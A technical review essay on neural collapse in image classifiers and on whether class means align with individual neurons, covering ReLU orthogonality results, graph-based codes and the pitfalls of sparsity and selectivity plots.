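Zhu and colleagues give 512 as the typical number of last-layer neurons for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Ten centred means in 512 dimensions have 9 × 512 = 4,608 free coordinates, because the tenth mean follows from the other nine. NC2 imposes 44 independent conditions on them. One more number sets the scale, and the remaining 4,563 describe the orientation, which NC2 leaves free. The objective f has the same value when each class has its own neuron as when the orientation is random. The centred means have a cosine of 0.949 with their axes in the first case, while the largest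 cosine is about 0.14 in the second.

Training the model by gradient descent does not favour the axes either. Rotating the starting point rotates every gradient, and therefore the whole path to the optimum. If the starting values are independent Gaussians with equal variance, all rotations of the starting point are equally likely, so all orientations of the final frame are too. The model therefore predicts alignment at chance level. If the class means of a real network are closer to the neuron axes than chance, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

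A simplex ETF is therefore not evidence for or against alignment with neurons, so the collapse measurements are no reason to become more or less confident that each class has its own neuron.

The proof relies on squared penalties and on activations that can take any value. A squared penalty is the same for the vectors (6, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3), since the squares add up to 36 in both. A penalty on absolute values would be 6 for the first and 12 for the second, so it would favour the vector on the neuron axis. The proof also fails for a ReLU layer, because RH may contain negative entries, which the layer can't produce. The next section covers what rotational freedom remains in that case.

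Zhu and colleagues also fixed the readout weights of a ResNet as a simplex ETF before training, reduced the number of last-layer neurons to the number of classes, and trained only the rest of the network. Accuracy on unseen images didn't suffer, and memory use fell by over 20%. So the earlier layers can learn to fit an orientation chosen in advance, as the model would suggest, although this result doesn't prove that every orientation is equally easy to learn.

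### How completely real networks collapse

The theorem describes perfect collapse, which real networks only approach. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that experiments never reach exact zeros and that there is no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed. In its own experiments, the smallest values for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 reached values about ten times lower. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found a similar difference in networks trained with squared error, where NC1 fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 but the NC2 measure fell only by a factor of 2.6 to 5.2. Activation vectors cluster around their class means much more completely than the class means form a regular frame.

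Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, go further and argue that standard training rarely attains collapse. They attribute this to a loophole in cross-entropy training when weight decay is applied to the readout W. Halving W and doubling H leaves the scores unchanged but cuts the penalty on W to a quarter. Training can therefore lower the loss by making activations longer, without improving the angles between them. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, this eventually stops lowering the loss, because H is also penalized and doubling it quadruples that penalty. The disagreement is over whether ordinary weight decay on the earlier layers restrains the activations enough to have the same effect.

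Koromilas and colleagues computed the *effective rank* of the class means' covariance matrix, which is r if the variance is spread evenly over r directions. For K class means that form a simplex ETF, it is K − 1. With cross-entropy, they found 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Two loss functions they designed, which use only the directions of activations and weights, raised the values to 9.0 and 99.0.

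Their evidence against NC1 is less convincing. They report effective ranks of 22.5 and 96.4 for the variation within classes and give the ideal value as 0. But effective rank depends only on how variance is distributed over directions, so it would stay the same if all within-class variation shrank by a factor of a thousand. These numbers are therefore compatible with the sharp fall in NC1 that other experiments found.

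None of this makes neuron alignment more or less likely. Rotating the class means also leaves their effective rank unchanged, so class means that are far from a simplex ETF can still have any orientation.

### What the bias and the labels change

NC2 concerns centred class means, which have the global mean subtracted. The angles between the raw means also depend on the global mean. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) examines this dependence purely theoretically, in the unconstrained features model with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The key factor is λ_b, the strength of the penalty on the readout's constants b.

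Squared error trains the scores to match *one-hot* labels, such as (1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 0) for dog. The average of these labels is not zero, so something has to supply the average. If b is free to do it, the raw class means add up to zero and form a simplex ETF themselves. If the penalty on b is large, the class means have to supply the average, and they approach an *orthogonal frame*, in which they are equally long and at right angles. The change is gradual. Let c = K√(nλ_Wλ_H), with n images per class and c below 1. Up to λ_b = c/(1 − c) the raw means form a simplex ETF, and beyond that the cosine between two of them is

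−β/(K − β), where β = c/(λ_b(1 − c)).

With three classes and c = 0.5, for example, the angle is 120 degrees for λ_b up to 1, 101.5 degrees at λ_b = 2, and 92 degrees at λ_b = 10. The centred means form a simplex ETF in every case.

An orthogonal frame can fit the one-neuron code better than a simplex ETF can, because perpendicular vectors can all lie exactly on neuron axes. They don't have to, because the proof above also works for squared error, which likewise depends only on the scores, so the orthogonal frame is just as free to rotate. The bias penalty changes the angles between the raw means, but not which neurons they involve.

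Massion and colleagues show that, within the model, one-hot labels do not pull the class means onto neuron axes one layer earlier, even though these labels put each class on its own axis in the space of scores. Rotating all the labels with a matrix Q changes the optimal readout to QW and Qb but leaves the optimal activations H unchanged. The possible class means are therefore the same for one-hot labels as for labels that have no zeros in them. After the rotation, the readout weights are no longer parallel to the class means, so NC3 no longer holds.

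### Structure that remains inside a collapsed class

The unconstrained features model uses only the images' labels, not the images. Zhu and colleagues found some support for this in networks that collapsed even on randomly assigned labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, show that the images still affect the learned features. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane & dog" and "cat & ship", and trained a ResNet on the merged labels. By the usual measures, the network collapsed to five class means.

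But within each merged class, the activation vectors of two airplanes were still closer together on average than those of an airplane and a dog. Yang and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions, ran a clustering algorithm that split each merged class in two, and trained a linear readout on the ten resulting groups. With the best possible matching of groups to classes, the readout reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes of the test set, compared with 50% for guessing from the correct merged label. A network trained on all ten labels did about as well as the readout.

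The separation was still there after 1,000 epochs. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and the weight decay. The separation also depended on the images. When the merged classes were natural groups from CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains.

These results concern single activation vectors, and they show that a class mean can miss structure within its class, even in a network that has collapsed by the usual measures. The mean of "airplane & dog" is the midpoint between two small clusters. If that mean lay exactly on a neuron axis, the neuron would identify the merged class, but the difference between airplanes and dogs could lie along other neurons, or along no neuron in particular. Clustering by distance and fitting a linear readout can't distinguish these cases, because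 rotating the basis doesn't change how well either method works.

### The "canonical representation hypothesis"

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the canonical representation hypothesis, under which three matrices become proportional to each other on each side of a linear layer with weights W: the average of hhᵀ over the activation vectors h, the average of ggᵀ over the loss gradients g at the same neurons, and WWᵀ on the output side or WᵀW on the input side. A rotation R of the activation space turns each matrix A into RARᵀ, so proportional matrices stay proportional in any rotated basis. Despite its name, the hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that networks settle on the canonical, or standard, basis. If all the relations hold, each matrix is proportional to a projection onto some subspace, and the activations are equally strong,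 on average, in every direction within it. For a classifier that fits its labels perfectly, Ziyin and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse, given an assumption about the gradients. The relations can hold whether or not the subspace is spanned by ten neuron axes.

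## How non-negative activations tie class means to groups of neurons

Rotating an optimum of the unconstrained features model gives another optimum, so the model does not determine the orientation of the class means. A ReLU rules out most rotations because they would create negative activations. If the class means are also orthogonal, each neuron can have a nonzero average for at most one class.

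### Orthogonal vectors without negative entries

Let u and v be the means of two classes in a layer with N neurons. They are orthogonal if

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_N v_N = 0.

The inner product of two class means is the sum, over neurons, of the products of their entries. After a ReLU, neither mean has a negative entry, so no product is negative and the sum is zero only if every product is zero. Two orthogonal class means therefore have disjoint supports, meaning that at least one of them is zero on each neuron. With K orthogonal class means, this holds for every pair. Hong and Ling (2024) state in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* that each neuron therefore has a nonzero entry in the class-mean matrix for at most one class.

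The proof is about class means, but it also constrains individual activation vectors. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so a neuron with a mean of zero for cats outputs zero for every cat image in the training set. But a neuron with a positive mean for cats may still output zero for many cat images.

Here is an example with three classes and six neurons:

| Class | Class mean | Centred class mean |
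|---|---|---|
| Cat | (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2) |
| Dog | (0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0) | (−2, 2, 2, 2, 2, −2) |
| Truck | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6) | (−2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 4) |

All three means have length 6, and the global mean is (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2). Each centred mean has squared length 24, and each pair has inner product −12, so every pairwise cosine is −1/2, as in a simplex ETF with three classes. For any number of classes K, orthogonal means of equal length still have equal lengths and equal angles after centring, so every pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1).

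The rotated code from the earlier comparison is orthogonal without disjoint supports, but only because half of the terms in each dot product are negative. Adding 2 to every entry gives a version that a ReLU layer could produce, and raises the cosine between any two classes from 0 to 0.8. Centring removes the added 2, so the centred means still form a perfect simplex ETF. The usual measurement of neural collapse uses centred means, so even in a ReLU layer it can't establish disjoint supports without the angles between the raw means.

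### How many neurons each class gets

Orthogonality doesn't determine how many neurons belong to each class or how the class's activity is spread among them. In the example, the dog mean could be (0, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0) instead. Its length would still be 6 and the angles between class means would stay the same, but its largest cosine with a neuron axis would rise from 0.5 to 0.83, and its participation ratio would fall from 4 to 1.8. In both versions, the supports don't overlap and every neuron has a selectivity of 1. Non-negative orthogonal means give each class its own group of neurons, which may contain one neuron or several.

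Non-negativity still greatly restricts how the class means can be oriented. Describing the orientation of ten orthogonal class means in a layer of 512 neurons takes 5,065 numbers if entries can be negative. If they cannot, it takes 502 numbers to describe how activity is divided within the groups, plus a choice of which neurons belong to which class.

The number of classes limits how far the class means can be from the neuron axes. A class with m neurons has a cosine of at least 1/√m with one of their axes. Since the groups don't overlap, a layer with N neurons and K classes has an average of at most N/K neurons per class, so the largest cosine for each class, averaged over the classes, is at least √(K/N). With ten classes and 512 neurons, this lower bound is 0.14, which is no better than chance. With 100 classes it is 0.44. If the layer has as many neurons as classes, the bound is 1 and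 each class has one neuron to itself. This would apply to a network like the one Zhu and colleagues trained, with only as many last-layer neurons as classes, if its class means were non-negative and orthogonal.

### When orthogonal class means minimise the loss

The layer keeps activations non-negative, but training has to make the class means orthogonal. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, derived this orthogonality for the unconstrained features model with squared error. They assumed equally many images per class, at least as many neurons as classes, squared penalties on weights and activations, and a readout without the constants b. If the penalties are weak enough that the optimal solution is nonzero, all activation vectors of a class are identical at every optimum, and the class means form an orthogonal frame. Omitting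 b matters because, as Massion and colleagues' analysis explains, a free b would turn the frame into a simplex ETF.

Their proof allows negative activations, so these orthogonal frames can have any orientation. Requiring non-negative activations rules out most of these frames but doesn't raise the minimum loss, because frames with disjoint supports were already among the optimal frames.

With cross-entropy, requiring non-negative activations also changes the angles between class means. Without this requirement, the raw means at the optimum form a simplex ETF. This is impossible after a ReLU because the ETF has negative cosines, while two non-negative vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart. Hong and Ling proved that for balanced classes and a readout without b, the means at the optimum with non-negative activations form an orthogonal frame. The readout weights still form a simplex ETF, since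 they can be negative. In the six-neuron example, the weights for "cat" would be proportional to (4, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2). Each neuron responds to only one class, but its activity also lowers the readout's scores for the other two.

Putting a ReLU after the free activations would make the model hard to train, because an entry that starts out negative has a gradient of zero and never changes. Tirer and Bruna avoided this by adding a weight matrix before the ReLU, so that the last-layer activations are max(0, W₁H₁) and only H₁ is free. They proved that these activations form an orthogonal frame at the optimum if the ReLU doesn't change the sum of the singular values of W₁H₁. They didn't prove that this condition always holds, but it held in all their numerical experiments. In one of them, with four classes of 50 samples each and 20 neurons, gradient descent converged to an orthogonal frame.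 They also trained a ResNet18 on MNIST and found similar curves for the collapse measures. However, they compared that network's centred means with a simplex ETF, so the results don't show whether its raw means were orthogonal.

### Unequal class sizes

Real datasets often have many more images of some classes than of others. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, showed that the class means remain orthogonal under cross-entropy, but their lengths change. For two classes j and k with n_j and n_k training images,

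‖μ_j‖² / ‖μ_k‖² = √(n_k/n_j) · M_j/M_k,

where M_k is the margin by which the score for class k exceeds the other scores on images of class k. The margin grows with the size of the class, so the two factors pull in opposite directions.

They trained a ResNet18 on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, with between 1,000 and 5,000 per class. For its settings, their formulas give margins of 4.5 for the smallest classes and 5.4 for the largest, so the means of the smallest classes should be about 1.4 times as long as those of the largest.

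A class can also be too small to get any neurons. If N is now the total number of training images, the class mean is zero when

n_k ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W λ_H.

All classes below this threshold also have identical readout weights, so the network can't distinguish between them. For the ResNet18 experiment, the formula gives a threshold of only 10 images. If the penalties on both weights and activations were ten times as strong, the threshold would be 1,000 images, and the two smallest classes would fall below it.

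Dang and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on unbalanced subsets of four image datasets. They compared the inner products of the raw class means with the predicted values, and the differences became small during training. This is better evidence for disjoint supports than centred measurements are. But to imitate the model, they added an explicit penalty on the last-layer activations, which ordinary training doesn't include.

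*Supervised contrastive loss* with a ReLU also gives orthogonal class means of equal length whatever the class sizes. This loss trains the activation vectors directly, without a readout. It is lower when the inner products between activation vectors, scaled to length 1, are large within classes and small between classes. In *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of applying a ReLU before the scaling. Inner products between non-negative vectors of length 1 lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is lowest when all products are 1 within classes and 0 between classes. An orthogonal frame achieves both if the layer has at least as many neurons as classes. Without the ReLU, products between classes can be negative, but they can't all reach −1 together. Moving one pair of classes further apart can then bring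 other pairs closer, and the class sizes affect the result.

They trained a ResNet-18 on versions of MNIST in which five digits had 1, 10 or 100 times as many images as the other five. With the ReLU, the raw class means were close to orthogonal in all three cases. Without it, the angles changed drastically as the imbalance grew. The class means also converged to an orthogonal frame on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although convergence was much worse when they kept the same batches throughout training instead of reshuffling the images.

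The ReLU didn't reduce accuracy. On balanced CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.3% with the ReLU and 72.2% without it. When half of the classes had 100 times as many images as the rest, accuracy was 43.8% with it and 43.5% without. For these tests, Kini and colleagues followed a common practice in contrastive learning and classified images from the activations before the last few layers, so they measured accuracy at an earlier layer than the one with orthogonal means.

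### What real inputs allow

All the theorems so far treat activations as free variables. A real network has to compute its activations from images, and disjoint supports make it easier to check whether it can produce collapsed activations. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no bias terms, complete collapse requires the weights β of a hidden neuron in the cat group to give the same positive pre-activation x·β, such as 1, for every cat image x in the training set, and x·β ≤ 0 for every other training image. Hong and Ling showed that collapse is possible in this network if and only if such a β exists for each class.

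Adding hidden neurons doesn't help, because each one must satisfy the same equations. If no linear function separates each class from the rest, the network can't collapse. Collapse is also generally impossible if the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are images per class. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and there are about 6,000 training images per digit, so β would have to satisfy about 6,000 equations with 784 weights. If the training images are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as images, a suitable β always exists.

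Adding a second hidden layer removes this obstacle. Hong and Ling proved that a sufficiently wide first layer with random weights makes the training images linearly independent if no two of them are parallel. The required width grows at least as fast as the number of images times the logarithm of that number. These results describe the optimum of a loss that penalises activations, and don't show that training reaches it.

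Classes that activate separate groups of neurons on the training set may also fail to do so on new images. Hong and Ling showed that, for two noisy classes drawn from Gaussian distributions, a classifier with one neuron per class can reach perfect neural collapse on the training data and still misclassify many new points.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, did follow the training process, for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. The network is trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, starting from small weights and moving in infinitely small steps. They assumed *orthogonally separable* data, in which any two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't.

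Early in training, each neuron's input weight vector stays short but changes direction. With two classes, the sign of a neuron's initial output weight determines which class it can come to respond to. Its input weight vector either turns towards the average input of that class or reaches a region where the neuron is inactive on all training data and stops learning. Eventually, every neuron that is still active responds to all inputs of one class and none of the other, so the activation vectors of different classes are orthogonal. Later, the activation vectors within a class converge to a common direction, although their lengths can still differ. The number of neurons that respond to each class therefore depends on the random starting weights, and nothing in this process reduces it to one.

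For more than two classes, the proof requires every neuron to lean towards one class at the start and the data to be more clearly separated than in the two-class case. With ten classes, inputs of equal length and the best possible separation between classes, any two inputs of the same class would need a cosine similarity above 0.73, which is far higher than in ordinary photographs.

Min and colleagues tested the result on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, which approximately satisfy the basic separability assumption once the average image is subtracted. In the trained network, the neurons' output weights lined up with the three predicted class directions, and their input weights resembled the average digits. This is direct evidence about individual neurons, but it comes from only three easy classes. Three principal components also captured the hidden activations with an error of about 0.2%, compared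 with 61% for the raw pixels. This error is the same in any basis, so it is evidence of collapse but not evidence that the classes use separate groups of neurons.

### A code with shared neurons and a lower loss

Orthogonal class means are not always optimal in deeper models. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied free activations followed by L weight matrices, with a ReLU after each matrix except the last. They used squared error and no bias terms, and penalised the squares of all the weights and free activations. They constructed a solution from a *complete graph*, a set of points (*vertices*) in which a line (an *edge*) joins every pair.

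Five vertices have ten edges, so this graph can encode ten classes. Each edge is a class, and each vertex is a neuron that is active for the edges that meet there. Assigning the edges to the digits 0 to 9 gives, for example:

| Neuron | Digits with a nonzero mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 7, 9 |
| 5 | 3, 6, 8, 9 |

Each digit activates two neurons, and each neuron responds to four digits. The mean for 0 is proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the mean for 1 to (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1/2. Digits 0 and 7 share no neuron and have a cosine of 0. No entry is negative, but the means aren't all orthogonal, so the disjoint-support proof doesn't apply. By the earlier formula, each neuron has a selectivity of 0.5.

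In the paper's construction, several neurons may share a vertex. A digit then activates two groups of neurons instead of two single neurons, but each active neuron still responds to exactly four digits. This arrangement appears in the hidden layers between the free activations and the last hidden layer.

The last hidden layer, where researchers usually measure class means, uses a different code. Each of its neurons sums the five values from the previous layer, with a weight of −1 for two of them and +1 for the other three. If the negative weights are for neurons 1 and 2, then up to a constant factor the pre-activation is −2 for digit 0, 0 for digits 1 to 6, and 2 for digits 7, 8 and 9, so after the ReLU the neuron responds only to 7, 8 and 9. There are ten ways to choose the two negative weights, so the layer needs at least ten neurons. Each neuron responds to three digits, and with one neuron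 per choice, each digit activates three neurons. The class means of two digits that shared a neuron in the previous layer now have a cosine of 1/3, and those of other pairs have a cosine of 0. After centring, these cosines become 0.05 and −0.43, whereas a simplex ETF with ten classes would have −0.11 for every pair.

Súkeník and colleagues proved that, if every layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes, this kind of solution has a lower loss than orthogonal class means when there are at least ten classes and L = 3, or at least six classes and L ≥ 4. Orthogonal class means remain optimal with two weight matrices or two classes, so the result is compatible with Tirer and Bruna's theorem, whose model has two weight matrices.

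Squared penalties on several matrices in a row favour low rank. If the layers before the final ReLU were linear, the penalties together would act like a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the final pre-activations, each raised to the power 2/L. As L grows, every nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount, so the penalty becomes roughly proportional to the rank. Ten orthogonal class means need rank ten in every layer. The graph solution needs only rank five until the last ReLU, which raises the rank to ten and lets the readout fit all ten labels.

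Gradient descent finds such solutions. In ten runs of the model with ten classes and L = 4, the intermediate class means had ranks between 5 and 8. In a ResNet20 with four fully connected layers on top, trained on CIFAR-10 with penalties only on the top layers and their input, the ranks were 5 or 6. With five layers on top and ordinary weight decay on the whole network, the class means at the third added layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. Some runs of the model, and at least one on MNIST with ordinary weight decay, reproduced the inner products of the graph solution.

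Rotating the class means leaves their inner products unchanged, but in the intermediate layers non-negativity again determines which classes each neuron responds to. Any arrangement with the same inner products as the five-neuron code gives each neuron a weight q for each vertex, and the neuron's mean for the class that joins vertices a and b is proportional to q_a + q_b. The inner products match only if, for every pair of different vertices, the products q_a q_b sum to zero over all neurons. Since q_a + q_b can't be negative for any class, at most one of a neuron's five weights is negative, and the other four are at least as large in absolute value. The sum of a neuron's products over all pairs is therefore positive unless at most one of its weights is nonzero. Because these sums must total zero across neurons, each active neuron has exactly one nonzero weight and responds only to the four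 classes that include that vertex.

How often this happens in practice depends on the training settings. On real images, Súkeník and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST in the runs with ordinary regularisation, while Tirer and Bruna used 0.0005 for their ResNet18. In the model, weak penalties and wide layers made gradient descent more likely to settle on orthogonal means, even though their loss was higher. Training could therefore plausibly produce disjoint groups of neurons in wide networks with little weight decay.

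### Where the argument fails

The disjoint-support proof needs non-negative activations. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but have the same support, so the proof doesn't apply to layers with tanh or other activation functions that can output negative numbers. It also doesn't apply to layers without a final ReLU, such as the output of Kini and colleagues' networks in their comparison runs, or the *residual stream* of a transformer, the running sum of layer outputs that passes from one layer to the next. A normalisation step that subtracts an average after the ReLU can make activations negative again. Averaging the ReLU outputs over all positions in an image, as ResNets do before the readout, keeps them non-negative, so the proof still applies.

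Nonzero class means also can't all be orthogonal if there are more classes than neurons. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet has 1,000 classes but only 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, so some classes must either share neurons or have a mean of zero. Dang and colleagues leave the optimal arrangement for this case as an open problem.

If the class means are only nearly orthogonal, their supports can overlap completely. Suppose each of ten classes has a mean of 1 on its own 51 neurons in a layer of 512, and 0.05 on all the others. The cosine between two classes is only 0.12, but every neuron has a nonzero mean for every class. A small cosine still limits how strongly the means overlap. For two non-negative means of length 1, the square of the smaller entry on each neuron is at most the product of the two entries, so these squares add up to no more than the cosine. In this example, a threshold of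 0.1 would recover ten disjoint groups, and a plot of activations sorted by class would show them as separate blocks over a faint background.

The further class means are from orthogonal, the more they can share neurons. Koromilas and colleagues found that class means on CIFAR-100 were far from a simplex ETF after cross-entropy training. Orthogonal raw means of equal length would have formed a simplex ETF after centring, so those networks didn't meet the conditions of the proof, whether or not their activations were non-negative.

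## What activation sparsity plots show about class means

Some common plots of neuron activity look sparse, or show a bright block for each class, even when the class means have no special relation to the neuron axes. A layer that gives each class its own group of neurons should also produce separate blocks when its activations are sorted by class, so these plots alone are not enough to establish that the class means align with neurons.

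### Three plots of the same layer

The most direct plot is a heat map with one row per class and one column per neuron. Each cell's colour shows the neuron's average output over many images of that class, so each row is a class mean. Some researchers instead plot *firing frequency*, the share of a class's images for which the neuron's output is above zero. The two plots can look very different. A neuron that outputs 20 for 5% of cat images and 0 for the rest has the same mean for cats as a neuron that outputs 1 for every cat image, but their firing frequencies are 0.05 and 1.

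Another common plot is a histogram of how many neurons are active for each image. It describes single activation vectors and doesn't use the class labels. Researchers also plot the distribution of the class selectivity index over the neurons in a layer. This distribution depends on the class means but doesn't show which class each neuron prefers. If every neuron responded only to cats, the distribution would look the same as if the neurons were divided equally among ten classes and each responded only to its own class.

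The table shows how the four codes from the earlier comparison would look if every image's activation vector equalled its class mean. The rotated code has 2 added to every entry so that a ReLU layer could produce it.

| Code | Heat map, with neurons sorted by preferred class | Active neurons per image | Selectivity of the eight neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron | One bright cell per class | 1 | Three at 1, five silent |
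| Group | A block of two bright cells per class | 2 | Six at 1, two silent |
| Combination | Each active neuron bright for two classes | 4 | Six at 0.333, two silent |
| Rotated | Every cell lit, at one of two brightness levels | 8 | Two at 0, three at 0.2, three at 0.5 |

The number of active neurons differs between the codes only because of how large the examples are. A combination code with two active neurons per class would have the same histogram as the group code. Of the three plots, only the heat map shows which neurons the classes share.

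### Sparse activations with flat class means

Suppose each of a layer's 512 neurons outputs 1 for a random 10% of the images in every class and 0 for the rest. A typical image activates about 51 neurons, and 90% of all activations are zero. But every class mean has the entry 0.1 on all 512 neurons. Each mean has a participation ratio of 512, the highest possible, and its largest cosine with a neuron axis is 0.044, the lowest possible. The class means are identical, so the heat map is a uniform grey. The neurons might be responding to brightness or camera angle, which vary within every class.

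The share of zeros can also stay the same while the class means change. If each neuron goes from firing for 10% of the images in every class to firing for 19% in one class and 9% in each of the other nine, it still fires for 10% of all images, assuming equally large classes. But its selectivity rises from 0 to 0.36. A histogram of active neurons would barely change.

In a ReLU layer, a neuron whose mean output for a class is zero must output zero for every image in that class. A class mean can therefore lie exactly on a neuron axis only if each image in the class activates at most one neuron. Sparse activations are necessary for exact alignment but don't guarantee it. Approximate alignment is possible even with dense activations, because most of the active neurons may have very small outputs.

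### A bright diagonal from random directions

Heat maps show the class means themselves, but the usual column order creates a pattern of its own. Neurons have no natural order, so researchers often sort the columns by each neuron's preferred class, starting with class 1 on the left. This puts the largest entry of every column on the diagonal.

Sorting neurons by the class they prefer produces a bright diagonal even when the heat map contains only random numbers. If the entries for ten classes are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest of each neuron's ten values is 1.54 on average. The ten values sum to zero on average, so the other nine average −1.54/9, or −0.17. With 512 neurons, about 51 prefer each class, and the sorted heat map shows ten bright blocks along the diagonal. With a thousand classes, the diagonal would average 3.24. The rows of this heat map are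 random directions, which have only a chance-level relation to the neuron axes.

Random class means also produce moderate selectivity. If a neuron's ten class means vary randomly around a common level, with a standard deviation of a third of that level, its selectivity index is about 0.23.

Finding each neuron's preferred class on one half of the images and drawing the heat map from the other half removes sampling noise, but random directions in activation space still produce a bright diagonal. If a neuron's true mean is the same for all classes and the differences come only from having few images, its preferred class will not stand out in the second half. A random direction, however, has real differences between its class means, so they reappear in new images.

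To control for this problem, a researcher can multiply the class means by a random rotation matrix, sort the new coordinates by preferred class, and make the same plot, repeating this for many rotations. If the diagonal is no brighter for the neurons than for the rotated coordinates, the heat map is not evidence that the class means align with neurons.

However, rotation makes some entries negative, so the other two plots are hard to compare. A ReLU produces exact zeros on the neuron axes, which almost never survive a random rotation. For example, the earlier rotation turned (6, 0, 0, 0) into (3, 3, 3, 3). Any count of zeros will therefore favour the neurons, whether or not the class means align with them.

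The selectivity index needs non-negative values too. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore subtracted the lowest value of each new coordinate from all of its values. This makes the index depend on the single image with the lowest value. If a coordinate averages 2 for one class and 0 for the others, and its lowest value for any image is −3, the shifted means are 5 and 3. The index is then 0.25, whereas a neuron with means of 2 and 0 scores 1.

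One way to avoid the shift is to standardise each column of the heat map by subtracting its average over the classes and dividing by its standard deviation, which works equally well for negative numbers. With ten classes, a neuron that responds to only one class then has a diagonal entry of 3, the highest possible value. If the class means are equally long and equally separated, as in neural collapse, randomly rotating them gives an average diagonal entry of about 1.67.

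A diagonal below that level can occur even when the pattern of activity isn't random. A neuron that responds equally to q of the ten classes has a diagonal entry of √((10 − q)/q), which is 2 for two classes and 1 for five. A combination code in which every neuron responds to half of the classes would therefore have a dimmer diagonal than random directions, although its pattern of zeros is far from random. The full distribution of entries would distinguish the two cases, because the neurons would have only two levels of activity and the rotated coordinates would have many.

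### Heat maps from trained networks

The measurements below date from 2015 to 2020 and come from image classifiers that are small by current standards, so they are best read as history. Of these, *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (Wu, Lin and Tang, 2015) comes closest to plotting class means directly. Wu, Lin and Tang replaced the ReLU with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. An extra term in the loss made the slope steeper during training. Afterwards they replaced the function with a step, so that every neuron outputs exactly 0 or 1 and its mean for a class is the fraction of that class's inputs on which it fires.

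For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues plotted these values for 1,000 classes and the 4,096 neurons of the last hidden layer. Some neurons fired for every image of certain "positive classes" and for no image of certain "negative classes". One of these neurons separated animals from artificial objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Others divided the classes in ways with no obvious meaning. Wu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the images that determined a neuron's output. These were dogs and car wheels for some neurons, but only textures or simple shapes for others.

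This resembles the combination code. Also, 42% of the activations were ones, so they were not sparse. Consider a class whose images activate 42% of the neurons on average. The entries of the class mean add up to 1,720, so the mean's length is at least 1,720/√4,096, or 26.9. No entry is above 1, so the mean's largest cosine with a neuron axis is at most 0.037. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.06. This bound applies to raw means, and the paper doesn't report the angles of the centred ones.

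The network classified 56.1% of the test images correctly. The same architecture with ReLUs, whose activations Wu and colleagues describe as quite sparse, classified 56.7% correctly. Networks with very different levels of activation sparsity can therefore be similarly accurate. But the training was designed to produce binary outputs, so the heat map doesn't show what class means look like in an ordinary ReLU network.

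To measure how much information a firing pattern loses, Wu and colleagues also converted the last-layer activations of ordinary ReLU networks to zeros and ones and retrained the readout. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.1% on ImageNet and from 75.4% to 62.4% on CIFAR-10. A plot of firing frequency can therefore omit much of the information that distinguishes the classes.

The scale of a plot can also make a class look more concentrated than it is. Wang and Chen (2019), in *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis*, report that fewer neurons are active for a given class in deeper layers of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. In the second fully connected layer of their MNIST network, one or two neurons stand out. But they passed the activations through a *softmax* before plotting them. This function raises e to the power of each value and divides each result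 by their total, which exaggerates differences. If a class mean is (20, 15, 15, 15), the softmax gives the first neuron 98% of the total. The participation ratio of the original mean is 3.7 out of 4, so the mean is spread almost equally across all four neurons.

### Measured selectivity

Rafegas and colleagues applied their index, which uses only the 100 images that activate a neuron most, to each of the five convolutional layers of VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier. In the third layer, about 5% of the neurons were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6, so their top 100 images came from about 40 classes or fewer. One hundred images picked at random would come from about 95 classes and give an index of 0.05, so these neurons clearly respond to class or to something associated with it. But 100 images are less than 0.01% of the 1.2 million in the dataset, and the index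 doesn't measure how a neuron responds to the rest, so it is evidence about the neuron's strongest responses to single images, not about its class means.

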